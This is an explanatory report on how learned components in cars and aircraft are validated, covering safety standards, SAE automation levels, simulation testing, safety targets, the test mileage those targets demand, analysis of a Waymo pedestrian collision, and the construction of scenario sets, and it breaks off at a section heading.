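# Human Oversight and Simulation-Based Validation of AI in Cars and Aircraft

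## Learned components in cars and aircraft, and the people who oversee them

For decades, engineers wrote the software in cars and aircraft line by line, but they now produce some of it by training neural networks on examples. A learned component is any part of a vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a network that picks out pedestrians in camera images. Nobody can check such a component by reading it. Validation, the work of showing that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use, therefore relies heavily on simulation, in which the software drives or flies through staged situations. It also relies on human oversight, both by people who watch the system and can step in and by people who decide whether it may enter service.

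### From a pedestrian to the brakes

A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street at dusk when a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. An automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task while it is active, has to detect the pedestrian and brake.

The car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) first record the scene. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 40 metres away, while localization software estimates where the car is. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, including whether the pedestrian will keep walking or step back. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, which control software converts into steering and braking commands.

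The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Suppose the chain needs half a second from the pedestrian's first step to firm braking, and the brakes slow the car at 6 metres per second squared. The car covers 7 metres before it brakes and 16 metres while braking, and stops 17 metres short of the pedestrian. Now suppose the perception network misses the dark coat against the dark road for another second and a half. The car covers a further 21 metres at full speed, has 12 metres left to brake in, and hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. The second car hits the pedestrian because the network was not good enough at dusk, although nothing broke and no programmer made a mistake.

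Designs differ in how much of this chain is learned. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes modular designs, which keep the stages separate, from end-to-end designs, which replace some or all of them with a learned mapping from sensor data to driving decisions. Tesla relies on an end-to-end design fed by cameras, according to *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2024). The robotaxi company Waymo uses a design between the two. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one learned encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model that handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A learned decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories.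 Engineers can train all of these parts together, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory.

The choice between a modular and an end-to-end design affects how testers can validate the system. In a modular car, a tester can feed dusk images to the pedestrian detector alone and count the misses. A pure end-to-end system may not produce a list of pedestrians to inspect, leaving the tester to check only whether it issues a braking command.

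The first learned functions to reach aviation regulators have been modest. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that Collins Aerospace took a small network that suggests cruise altitudes to the pilot through a US Federal Aviation Administration procedure for novel cases. The company chose this network because its errors would do little harm. Researchers have also studied a more critical use, compressing the decision tables of a new collision-avoidance system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced version of one such table exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

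### Why tracing requirements to code breaks down

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. DO-178C is the corresponding standard for aircraft software. Both require more rigorous work when a failure could do more harm. The levels of rigour are called automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) for cars, with D the highest, and design assurance levels (DAL) for aircraft, with A the highest.

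Under both standards, developers trace requirements to code. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a trace as typically a comment above a function in the source code, giving the number of the requirement that the function fulfils. Engineers working under DO-178C first break each high-level requirement into low-level ones, until a programmer could write the code from them without asking anything further. The traces then expose code that has no requirement, which may do something nobody wanted, and requirements that have no code, which were probably forgotten.

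To fully specify "the system shall detect pedestrians at dusk", engineers would have to define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, precisely enough to program. If they could do that, they would program it and would not need a network. This is the core of Aravantinos and Diehl's argument, and they attribute the difficulty more to the kind of function people give to networks than to networks as such. The collision-avoidance work supports their argument, because it has a table that serves as a complete specification, which pedestrian detection lacks. Christensen and colleagues could therefore compare the network with the table at every point of a grid and store a correction wherever the two differed.

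Inspecting the finished network does not help much either. Its code is short and generic, and its behaviour depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Aravantinos and Diehl class these as memory values, not code, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Aircraft software developers normally measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise, to find code they have not tested. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every neuron in a neural network takes some part in processing every input, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. The measure therefore no longer shows what remains untested. Developers also cannot require every test to pass, because some rate of error is normal for the tasks that networks do.

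Aravantinos and Diehl suggest tracing requirements to the training data, the network's architecture and the settings of the training run instead. Between the requirement and the data they put a "domain coverage model", which splits a vague term like "urban" into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on, so that each image has a stated reason for being in the set. For the pedestrian, such a model would have an entry for dusk, and an assessor could count the images under it. This count is useful evidence that the developers considered dusk, but it doesn't show whether the network works at dusk.

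Christensen and colleagues cite work that adapted conventional assurance to learned components up to DAL C, two levels below the most stringent, for selected functions such as classifying runway signs. Above that level, they see a need for methods specific to AI. The aviation committees began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which lists why developers cannot rely on the existing standards. The standard intended to fill those gaps was still forthcoming in August 2026.

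### Hazards without a fault

Engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. That assumption fails in the collision at dusk, and ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), addresses such cases. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are either gaps in the specification or technology that falls short of what the specification requires. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a specific feature of a situation, activates it. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. In the dusk collision, the insufficiency is the network's poor detection of dark clothing in low light, and the triggering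 condition is a person in a dark coat at that hour.

ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while responsible for watching. It excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. A car maker needs both standards because a camera can fail, or it can work as designed and still be inadequate for safe driving.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It adds a life cycle for datasets, a method for deriving safety requirements for AI elements, a model of how errors arise in those elements, and measures for the time after release, including retraining. It contains few hard criteria because, according to ISO, uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements. Each project therefore has to build its own argument that its AI elements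 are safe. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, objects that the document does not define how a learned component should reach a given ASIL, which is what a customer or assessor will ask about.

### Who drives, who watches, who acts

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the common vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine share the work of driving. It starts from the driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

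The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a function, including road types, speeds, weather and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Such a vehicle should not drive itself at dusk, which is outside its ODD.

Fallback is the response when the system fails or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD). A person can take over the driving, or a person or an automated system can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

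| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | User, on request |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| 5, full automation (no ODD limits) | System | System | System |

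The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car may well brake for the pedestrian, but the driver must watch the road and brake if the car does not. At Level 3 the user may look away and only has to be receptive to a takeover request, as a person notices a fire alarm without listening for it. After the request the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. At 50 km/h the car reaches the pedestrian in less than three seconds, so the ADS has to deal with the pedestrian without the user's help. The user can help with problems that develop more slowly, such as a failing radar or the approaching end of the ODD. At Level 4 the person on board is a passenger, and the system may even delay a request to hand over control.

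SAE International stresses that manufacturers assign these levels and that no test can measure them. A level specifies who or what is supposed to act, which may differ from what happens in practice. A Level 4 system on a trial car stays Level 4 even with a trained supervisor at the wheel, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the designated fallback. Momentary interventions do not count as driving automation, so a car with automatic emergency braking can be Level 0. Aircraft have no SAE levels; the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI functions on its own scale, from assistance through human–AI teaming to advanced automation.

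### Putting the system in the loop

Testers could record a drive at dusk and replay it to the perception network to see whether it detects a pedestrian, but the recording doesn't change if the software brakes. In closed-loop simulation, the system's actions change what it senses next. If the software brakes, the simulated car slows and the pedestrian grows more slowly in the image.

Engineers name closed-loop tests after the part of the real system they include. In software-in-the-loop testing, the actual driving software runs in a simulated street on ordinary computers, with as many copies as the budget allows. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the car's own computer or another physical part receives simulated inputs, which can reveal timing problems and overloads. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves on a track or test rig while some or all of its surroundings are virtual, including,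 for example, a pedestrian it must brake for.

Lambertenghi and colleagues note that names such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" do not specify which components are real and which are simulated. They list six to ask about: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the localization, the vehicle's motion, and the computer with its software. A vehicle-in-the-loop test might use real brakes and tyres while a computer injects a simulated pedestrian into the system, bypassing the camera. Such a test gives good evidence about stopping distance but none about whether the camera would detect a pedestrian in a dark coat. Every simulated part also introduces some reality gap, a difference between what happens in the simulation and what would happen on the street.

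### The people

The driver or pilot uses the finished product. In a car, the SAE level determines the driver's role, which ranges from constant monitoring to no role at all. A pilot using the Collins altitude adviser stays in the loop throughout and can ignore its suggestions.

A trial supervisor, called a safety driver in a car or a safety pilot in an aircraft, sits in a vehicle whose automated system is not yet trusted. The supervisor must watch constantly and be able to take control, even when the product's eventual users will not have to do either. A disengagement is any end to automated control during a trial, whether the supervisor or the system initiates it.

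Remote staff support vehicles with no driver on board through either remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives advice while the vehicle controls its own steering and braking. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant identifies it through the cameras as an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance in real time, so a delay in the video link creates an additional safety problem.

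The person or, more often, the committee that approves a release does not operate the car or aircraft. Approvers read the evidence, usually set out as a safety case, and decide whether the software may go into service. Waymo says it deploys a new version only after its safety framework confirms the absence of unreasonable risk. In aviation, the regulator must also agree. A safety driver who brakes in time saves one pedestrian, but a release decision applies to every vehicle that runs the software, and a whole fleet may carry the same network with the same weakness at dusk.

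### The order of the work

The team first sets a safety target and builds a set of scenarios. It runs them in simulation and checks the simulator against reality, then moves to supervised trials on tracks, on public roads or in the air. During this work, engineers design the on-board monitors and the means of human override. The release decision follows, and vehicles are then monitored in service. Ullrich and colleagues treat the process as a loop, because data from service is used in the next round of training, and much of the safety evidence may have to be produced again for a retrained network.

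## Setting the safety target and counting the evidence it needs

Suppose a robotaxi fleet uses the network that misses pedestrians in dark coats at dusk. The fleet kills one pedestrian per 200 million miles, and nobody else. Developers and regulators use four kinds of safety target, and whether this fleet may drive depends on which one they apply.

### Four targets

The easiest target to explain is to crash less often than the average human driver. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock put the American rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The dusk fleet's rate is 0.5, so it passes. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving similarly made causing less harm than human driving a condition for licensing.

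This target lets a fleet kill pedestrians whom human drivers would not have killed, provided it saves more people elsewhere. It also depends on which crashes the average includes. The 1.09 figure includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate, and crashes involving drunk drivers, which make up 41% of fatal crashes. A developer can make its own fleet look safer by choosing easy roads. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

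United Nations rules use a competent and careful human driver instead. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes a careful driver, who notices a risk in time, from a competent one, who has the skill to deal with it. The dusk fleet fails this test if an attentive person would have seen the pedestrian, however good its overall record. The target permits any crash that a competent and careful driver could not have prevented, even if a car with lidar could have. Its weakness is that somebody has to define the driver. Proposed wording for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* of UNECE, the UN commission that writes the vehicle rules, would let manufacturers choose among several methods of doing so, as long as they explain the one they use.

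Most developers and the ISO standards aim for the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* calls this the current definition of safety in industry and regulation, and adds that the industry has no consensus on how to show it. The definition sets no numerical limit on risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the principles that ISO 21448 offers for setting one. A team can require that the system prevents more harm than it causes, that it is at least as safe as comparable existing systems, that it adds little to the lowest natural death rate in the population, or that further risk reduction is no longer practicable.

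The dusk fleet could pass or fail here. If the team knew about dark coats and could have fixed the problem with more training images, the risk is hard to defend. This flexibility lets a team reject a danger that falls mainly on pedestrians even when the average looks fine. But the developer usually both picks the criteria and judges the result, so an assessor should check that the team set the criteria before it saw the data.

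For large airliners, European and US guidance puts the acceptable probability of a failure condition that would destroy the aircraft at about one in a billion per flight hour. At an average of 25 mph, the dusk fleet kills someone every 8 million hours. That is 125 times the airliner limit, which human drivers would exceed by even more.

The limit of one in a billion hours applies to each failure condition, though people often misread it as the permitted crash rate of the whole aircraft. Regulators started from a target of one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours and divided it among an assumed hundred or so failure conditions that could each cause one. A manufacturer could therefore make a hazard look smaller by splitting it into several conditions. The limit also does not apply directly to software errors, for which certifiers require rigorous development (the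 DALs) instead of a probability. A learned component fits this scheme badly because testers can measure its error rate, which is usually far above one in a billion.

### Modelling an attentive driver

Engineers apply the careful-driver target by modeling such a driver, putting the model in the same simulated conflict as the ADS and comparing the outcomes. Waymo calls its model NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses it.

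The model's first input is a response time. Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line relating the response times of people who were looking at the road when a conflict began to how long the surprising event took to unfold, because people react sooner to an abrupt swerve than to a slow drift. Raising the line represents a slower driver, and lowering it represents a quicker one. Waymo compares its system with a quicker driver in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles.

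After the response time, the simulated driver brakes, swerves left or swerves right. The simulation tries all three and keeps the best outcome, whereas a human driver can try only one. Another model estimates the probability of serious injury from any impact. Waymo counts an impact as a serious-injury event if that probability is at least 1.5% for a child pedestrian or 10% for an adult pedestrian. The ADS must match or beat NIEON on both collisions and serious-injury events within each group of similar scenarios, though it may do worse in individual scenarios.

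Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives like NIEON all the time, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. That makes it a stricter standard than the average driver. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes. NIEON removed 84% of the serious-injury risk, and Waymo's system removed 93%. However, Waymo did all of this work on its own product, and driver models can be badly wrong.

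Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, showed this for the two driver models in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. They took 38 near-crashes where another car had cut in abruptly, all from a US study of everyday driving, and replaced the human driver's reaction with each model's. Without any reaction, 24 would have ended in a crash.

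One model waits 1.15 seconds after the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then brakes if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. It braked later than the real drivers in most cases, by a median of half a second, and crashed in three conflicts where the real drivers had not. The fixed delay explains why. If a car 1.8 metres wide moves sideways at 1.5 metres per second out of a lane 3.5 metres wide, it is already 1.25 metres into the model's lane by the time the model can brake.

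The second model estimates where the other car is heading. It avoided every crash but braked a median of 0.7 seconds before the humans did, and once braked for a car two lanes away. An ADS could beat the first model and still be worse than ordinary drivers, or it might fail against the second because of a crash that no person could have prevented. Two thirds of the near-crash drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was probably average or slightly worse at driving, which makes the first model's late braking harder to justify.

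### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and hurried across the road between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries.

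Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives an impact speed of under 6 mph and says that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB account supports the 17 mph and the braking but contains no impact speed or human comparison. Those two figures come from Waymo alone, and its post includes none of the inputs to the calculation.

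The result depends heavily on the inputs. If both the car and the modelled driver brake at 7 metres per second squared and reach the girl at the same spot, the whole difference between 14 and 6 mph comes from the car starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier. A modelled driver with a slightly quicker response would have done as well as the car.

In the comparison, the human driver also approaches at the car's speed. On the same assumptions, a driver going 12 mph would have stopped before reaching her with any realistic response time. It is unclear whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly. The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. When NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation, it noted that the collision happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked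 vehicles nearby. Fox News reported that the regulator was examining whether the car had shown appropriate caution.

NIEON cannot show whether an attentive person would have driven past the queue at 17 mph. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict from responding once in one, and their model measures only the response. Even if the 14 mph figure is right, it shows only that the car reacted faster than an attentive person would have.

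### Miles without a failure

A safety target stated as a rate raises the question of how much driving would prove that the target has been met. For cars, the argument goes back to Kalra and Paddock, whose simplest case is a test in which nothing goes wrong.

Let r be the probability of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below r needs a clean record so long that a car with rate r would achieve it by luck with a probability of only 1 − C:

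(1 − r)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − r). For a very small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence the numerator is −ln(0.05), or about 3. The test therefore has to last about three times the average interval between failures. For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

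Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours through testing would take about 3 billion hours, or 3,400 years with a hundred aircraft flying continuously. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini for the point that testing alone cannot demonstrate such reliability. Aircraft certifiers have never relied on testing alone to do so.

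The 275 million miles are a minimum, and are enough only if nobody dies during the test. If someone does, the team can't keep driving until the average death rate looks good again, because this raises the chance that an unsafe system passes, as Betschinske and colleagues explain. The team has to modify the car where necessary and start a new test, unless it planned from the outset for a longer test that allows for a death. Allowing for one death takes 435 million miles.

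Proving that a car is better than human drivers takes much more. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 54 people and the car about 43. The car's count could easily vary by 6 or 7 in either direction through chance, so the gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Even then, the test has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement, and raising that to 80% takes 11 billion miles. For an improvement of 5%, the figure is 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock give these mileages, all at 95% confidence:

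| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below human drivers' (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The death rate for human drivers is also uncertain, and it changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars got safer. A fleet that beats today's rate may therefore not beat the rate at the end of its test.

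The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk. Zhao and colleagues point out that a software update can break this assumption. A retrained network may no longer perform badly at dusk but may now do so in rain, and the earlier miles contain no information about the new weakness. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 300 miles a day, would need ten months to cover 275 million miles. If the developer updates the software every two months, each version covers only about a fifth of that total. The earlier miles still count as evidence to the extent that the developer can show what the update left unchanged.

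### Getting by with fewer miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone and would need other methods as well. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply from that April, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars, and that about a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers.

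Counting crashes instead of deaths produces a result sooner. The Waymo study covered roughly 50 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 200 crashes and Waymo had about 64. Counting deaths over that distance would tell us almost nothing, since a system exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 58% chance of causing none. But using crashes as a proxy for deaths assumes a fixed ratio between the two. The dusk fleet might have very few crashes but hit a pedestrian at speed in most of them.

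Another reply, in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, comes from a researcher who reworked the RAND calculation. The researcher argues that everyone who develops a vehicle takes many precautions, and that these justify some confidence in its safety before it has driven a mile. The reworked calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, which combines partial prior knowledge with the miles driven and takes the most pessimistic result that the prior knowledge allows.

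A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a car's death rate is either equal to the human rate or half of it, and the team is 90% sure, before any driving, that it is half. After 137 million miles without a death, the team can be 95% sure. If it starts out only 50% sure, it needs 540 million miles, which is more than the simple formula gives. The researcher concedes that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. I would add that the developer has a strong incentive to start with high confidence.

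An assessor should therefore ask where the 90% came from.

More recently, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten the test, starting from the problem of automatic emergency braking that sometimes brakes for no reason. One way is to count the false braking events instead of the collisions they cause. Suppose the team accepts one such collision per 10 million kilometres. If another car is following closely in 20% of cases, and its driver fails to react in 5% of those, only one false braking event in a hundred ends in a collision. The team can then accept one false braking event per 100,000 kilometres, so it needs to drive 300,000 kilometres without false braking instead of 30 million without a collision. This reduction depends on the 20% and 5% estimates being accurate.

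Redundancy similarly reduces the evidence needed. If a camera and a lidar each independently miss one pedestrian in a thousand, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Fog that blinds both sensors removes most of that benefit. The review found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all ten approaches, including simulated driving and scenario-based testing, and concluded that none could fully replace tests on real roads.

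Scenario tests can still provide much of the evidence if the team knows how often each scenario occurs. Zhao and colleagues calculate the overall risk by multiplying the failure probability in each type of scenario by its frequency and adding up the results. Suppose the fleet meets a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk once every 20,000 miles and kills one in 10,000 of them, which gives the rate of one death per 200 million miles. Showing by driving that the rate is no higher would take 600 million miles without a death. In simulation it would take about 30,000 dusk crossings without a death, and importance sampling, which tests dangerous cases more often and corrects for the overrepresentation, can reduce that number further. The method works only if the simulated crossings resemble real ones and the figure of 20,000 miles is right.

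## Building the set of test scenarios

A team that estimates risk scenario by scenario must first list the scenarios. If the list omits a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, the total leaves out the risk of hitting her and will be too low, however many simulations the team runs.

Annex III of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out a procedure for building the list of test scenarios. The regulation covers EU approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, and its current version dates from 24 March 2026. ISO 34502, published in 2022, is the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation.

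### From the ODD to a single run

The team first describes the ODD, including the other road users and any limits on the service. For a robotaxi, this might be mapped city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day or at dusk, without snow.

Next, the team lists the objects that the car can meet there and what each can do. The European Commission's example table lists ten events for other vehicles, such as braking ahead or cutting in. It lists three for pedestrians, which are crossing on a crosswalk, crossing elsewhere and walking beside the road. The table also has rows for animals, debris and stray shopping carts.

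The team then maps each event to a response. If a pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk, the car should yield, slow down or stop. If an oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane, possible responses include moving out of the lane. If the team's planning software always keeps the car in its lane, the team discovers that gap at this stage.

So far the scenarios are sentences, which engineers call functional scenarios. A logical scenario replaces the sentence with parameters and a range for each. A concrete scenario fixes one value per parameter, and a simulator can run it. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) traces these layers to PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving. It also counts an abstract layer, which puts the sentence into a formal language before anyone chooses ranges.

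| Layer | The pedestrian at dusk |
|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of the car at dusk |
| Abstract | Pedestrian: on the kerb at the start, in the car's lane at the end; light: dusk |
| Logical | Car at 30–50 km/h; distance 15–60 m; walking speed 3–8 km/h; light 3–400 lux |
| Concrete | Car at 50 km/h; distance 40 m; walking speed 5 km/h; light 10 lux |

The ranges matter because a team that sets the minimum distance at 30 metres excludes the hardest cases. The European Commission therefore requires manufacturers to support such assumptions with evidence, for example from recorded driving or crash research. It also says that the values for critical scenarios should not be limited to those already found in databases.

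### Nominal, critical and failure scenarios

The European Commission sorts scenarios into three classes. Nominal scenarios cover the situations of ordinary driving. Critical scenarios force the system into an emergency response, either because a rare event occurs or because the system handles a condition poorly, such as low sun in its cameras. Failure scenarios start with a broken component. If the car depends on remote functions, the set must also include their failures. For example, the video link might drop while a remote assistant is deciding whether the object in the lane is an empty bag.

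Teams can derive scenarios of each class from knowledge or from data. In the knowledge-based approach, experts work through the hazards systematically. For example, an expert who knows how cameras behave in low contrast might propose the dark coat. In the data-based approach, engineers classify events in recorded traffic and crashes. Experts miss hazards they have never imagined, and recordings contain few rare events, so a set built in only one of these ways is likely to have gaps.

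Some scenarios are compulsory wherever the ODD includes them. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The EU rule did not apply to the Santa Monica collision, but Waymo's car would probably have narrowly failed it. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to just under 6 mph, a reduction of about 18 km/h.

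The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced a diagram in these scenarios but otherwise left them unchanged, and it added a separate list for automated valet parking. A parking car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision in its direction of travel. In one test, the tester places the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The test's weakness is that the manufacturer specifies this object, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could thus be tested with an object the size of an older child, unless the approval authority uses its power to demand more.

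According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN's vehicle forum adopted a general regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, in June 2026. The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, from the forum's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA), covers the same three classes of situation (nominal, critical and failure).

### A car cuts in

Suppose an automated car is driving on a motorway when a slower car from the next lane moves into the gap ahead of it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the lane-keeping rule, lists the parameters of this scenario, including both cars' speeds, the gap between them, the sideways speed of the car cutting in, the lane width, the road surface and the light.

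The regulation contains no distributions for these parameters, so the ones below are invented. The road is straight and dry, with lanes 3.5 metres wide, and three parameters vary.

| Parameter | Range | Assumed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Speed difference | 1–15 m/s | Normal: mean 5, standard deviation 3 |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5–100 m | Log-normal: median 30 m, about two thirds between 18 and 49 m |
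| Sideways speed | 0.4–2 m/s | Normal: mean 1, standard deviation 0.3 |

The pass criterion uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the speed difference. The United Nations requires the automated car to avoid a collision if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the speed difference and the other car holds its speed. The clock starts when that car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

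For a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 10/12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds. The formula describes a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². It closes 3.5 metres of the gap while waiting and another 8.3 metres while braking to the other car's speed. It therefore needs a gap of 11.8 metres, which would take 1.18 seconds to close at 10 m/s.

The European Commission uses a slightly stricter limit for driverless vehicles. The values in its table correspond to a delay of 0.25 seconds, which gives a limit of 1.08 seconds at 10 m/s. If passengers are standing or not wearing belts, the limit rises to 2.24 seconds because the calculation assumes braking at only 2.4 m/s², presumably to keep people on their feet. At this speed, the rules therefore permit a shuttle with standing passengers, but not an ordinary driverless car, to hit a car that cuts in 20 metres ahead. The limits apply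 in all weather, although no car can brake at 6 m/s² on ice. An assessor should ask whether the ODD excludes icy roads and, if not, how the manufacturer deals with them.

Both rules also require that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before timing starts. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of its lane has to move 1.15 metres sideways to reach that point. If it moves sideways faster than about 1.6 m/s, it covers that distance in less than 0.72 seconds, and the duty to avoid a collision no longer applies.

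Now suppose the system under test needs 0.6 seconds after the clock starts to begin braking, and then brakes at 8 m/s². These five concrete scenarios show the possible outcomes under the UN rule:

| Speed difference | Gap | Sideways speed | TTC | Limit | Must avoid? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 35 m | 0.8 m/s | 8.75 s | 0.68 s | Yes | No collision, pass |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.50 s | 1.18 s | Yes | No collision, pass |
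| 10 m/s | 12 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.20 s | 1.18 s | Yes | Collision at 2 m/s, fail |
| 10 m/s | 11 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.10 s | 1.18 s | No | Collision at 4.5 m/s, excused |
| 12 m/s | 20 m | 1.8 m/s | 1.67 s | 1.35 s | No, too little warning | No collision |

The collision from 11 metres would be a failure under the EU limit. Even under the UN rule, the system may not switch itself off or give up braking just because a collision is excused.

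If the team draws its runs at random, nearly all of them will resemble the harmless case with a 35-metre gap. Under the assumed distributions, the system fails to avoid a collision it should have avoided in only about one cut-in in a thousand. A thousand random runs would have about a 40% chance of including no such failure, so teams use accelerated sampling to search for them.

The example also samples the three parameters independently, and real drivers probably leave a larger gap when they are much slower than the car behind. A team with recordings should fit the parameters jointly. Otherwise it will spend much of its effort testing cut-ins that hardly anyone makes.

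### Writing scenarios for a simulator

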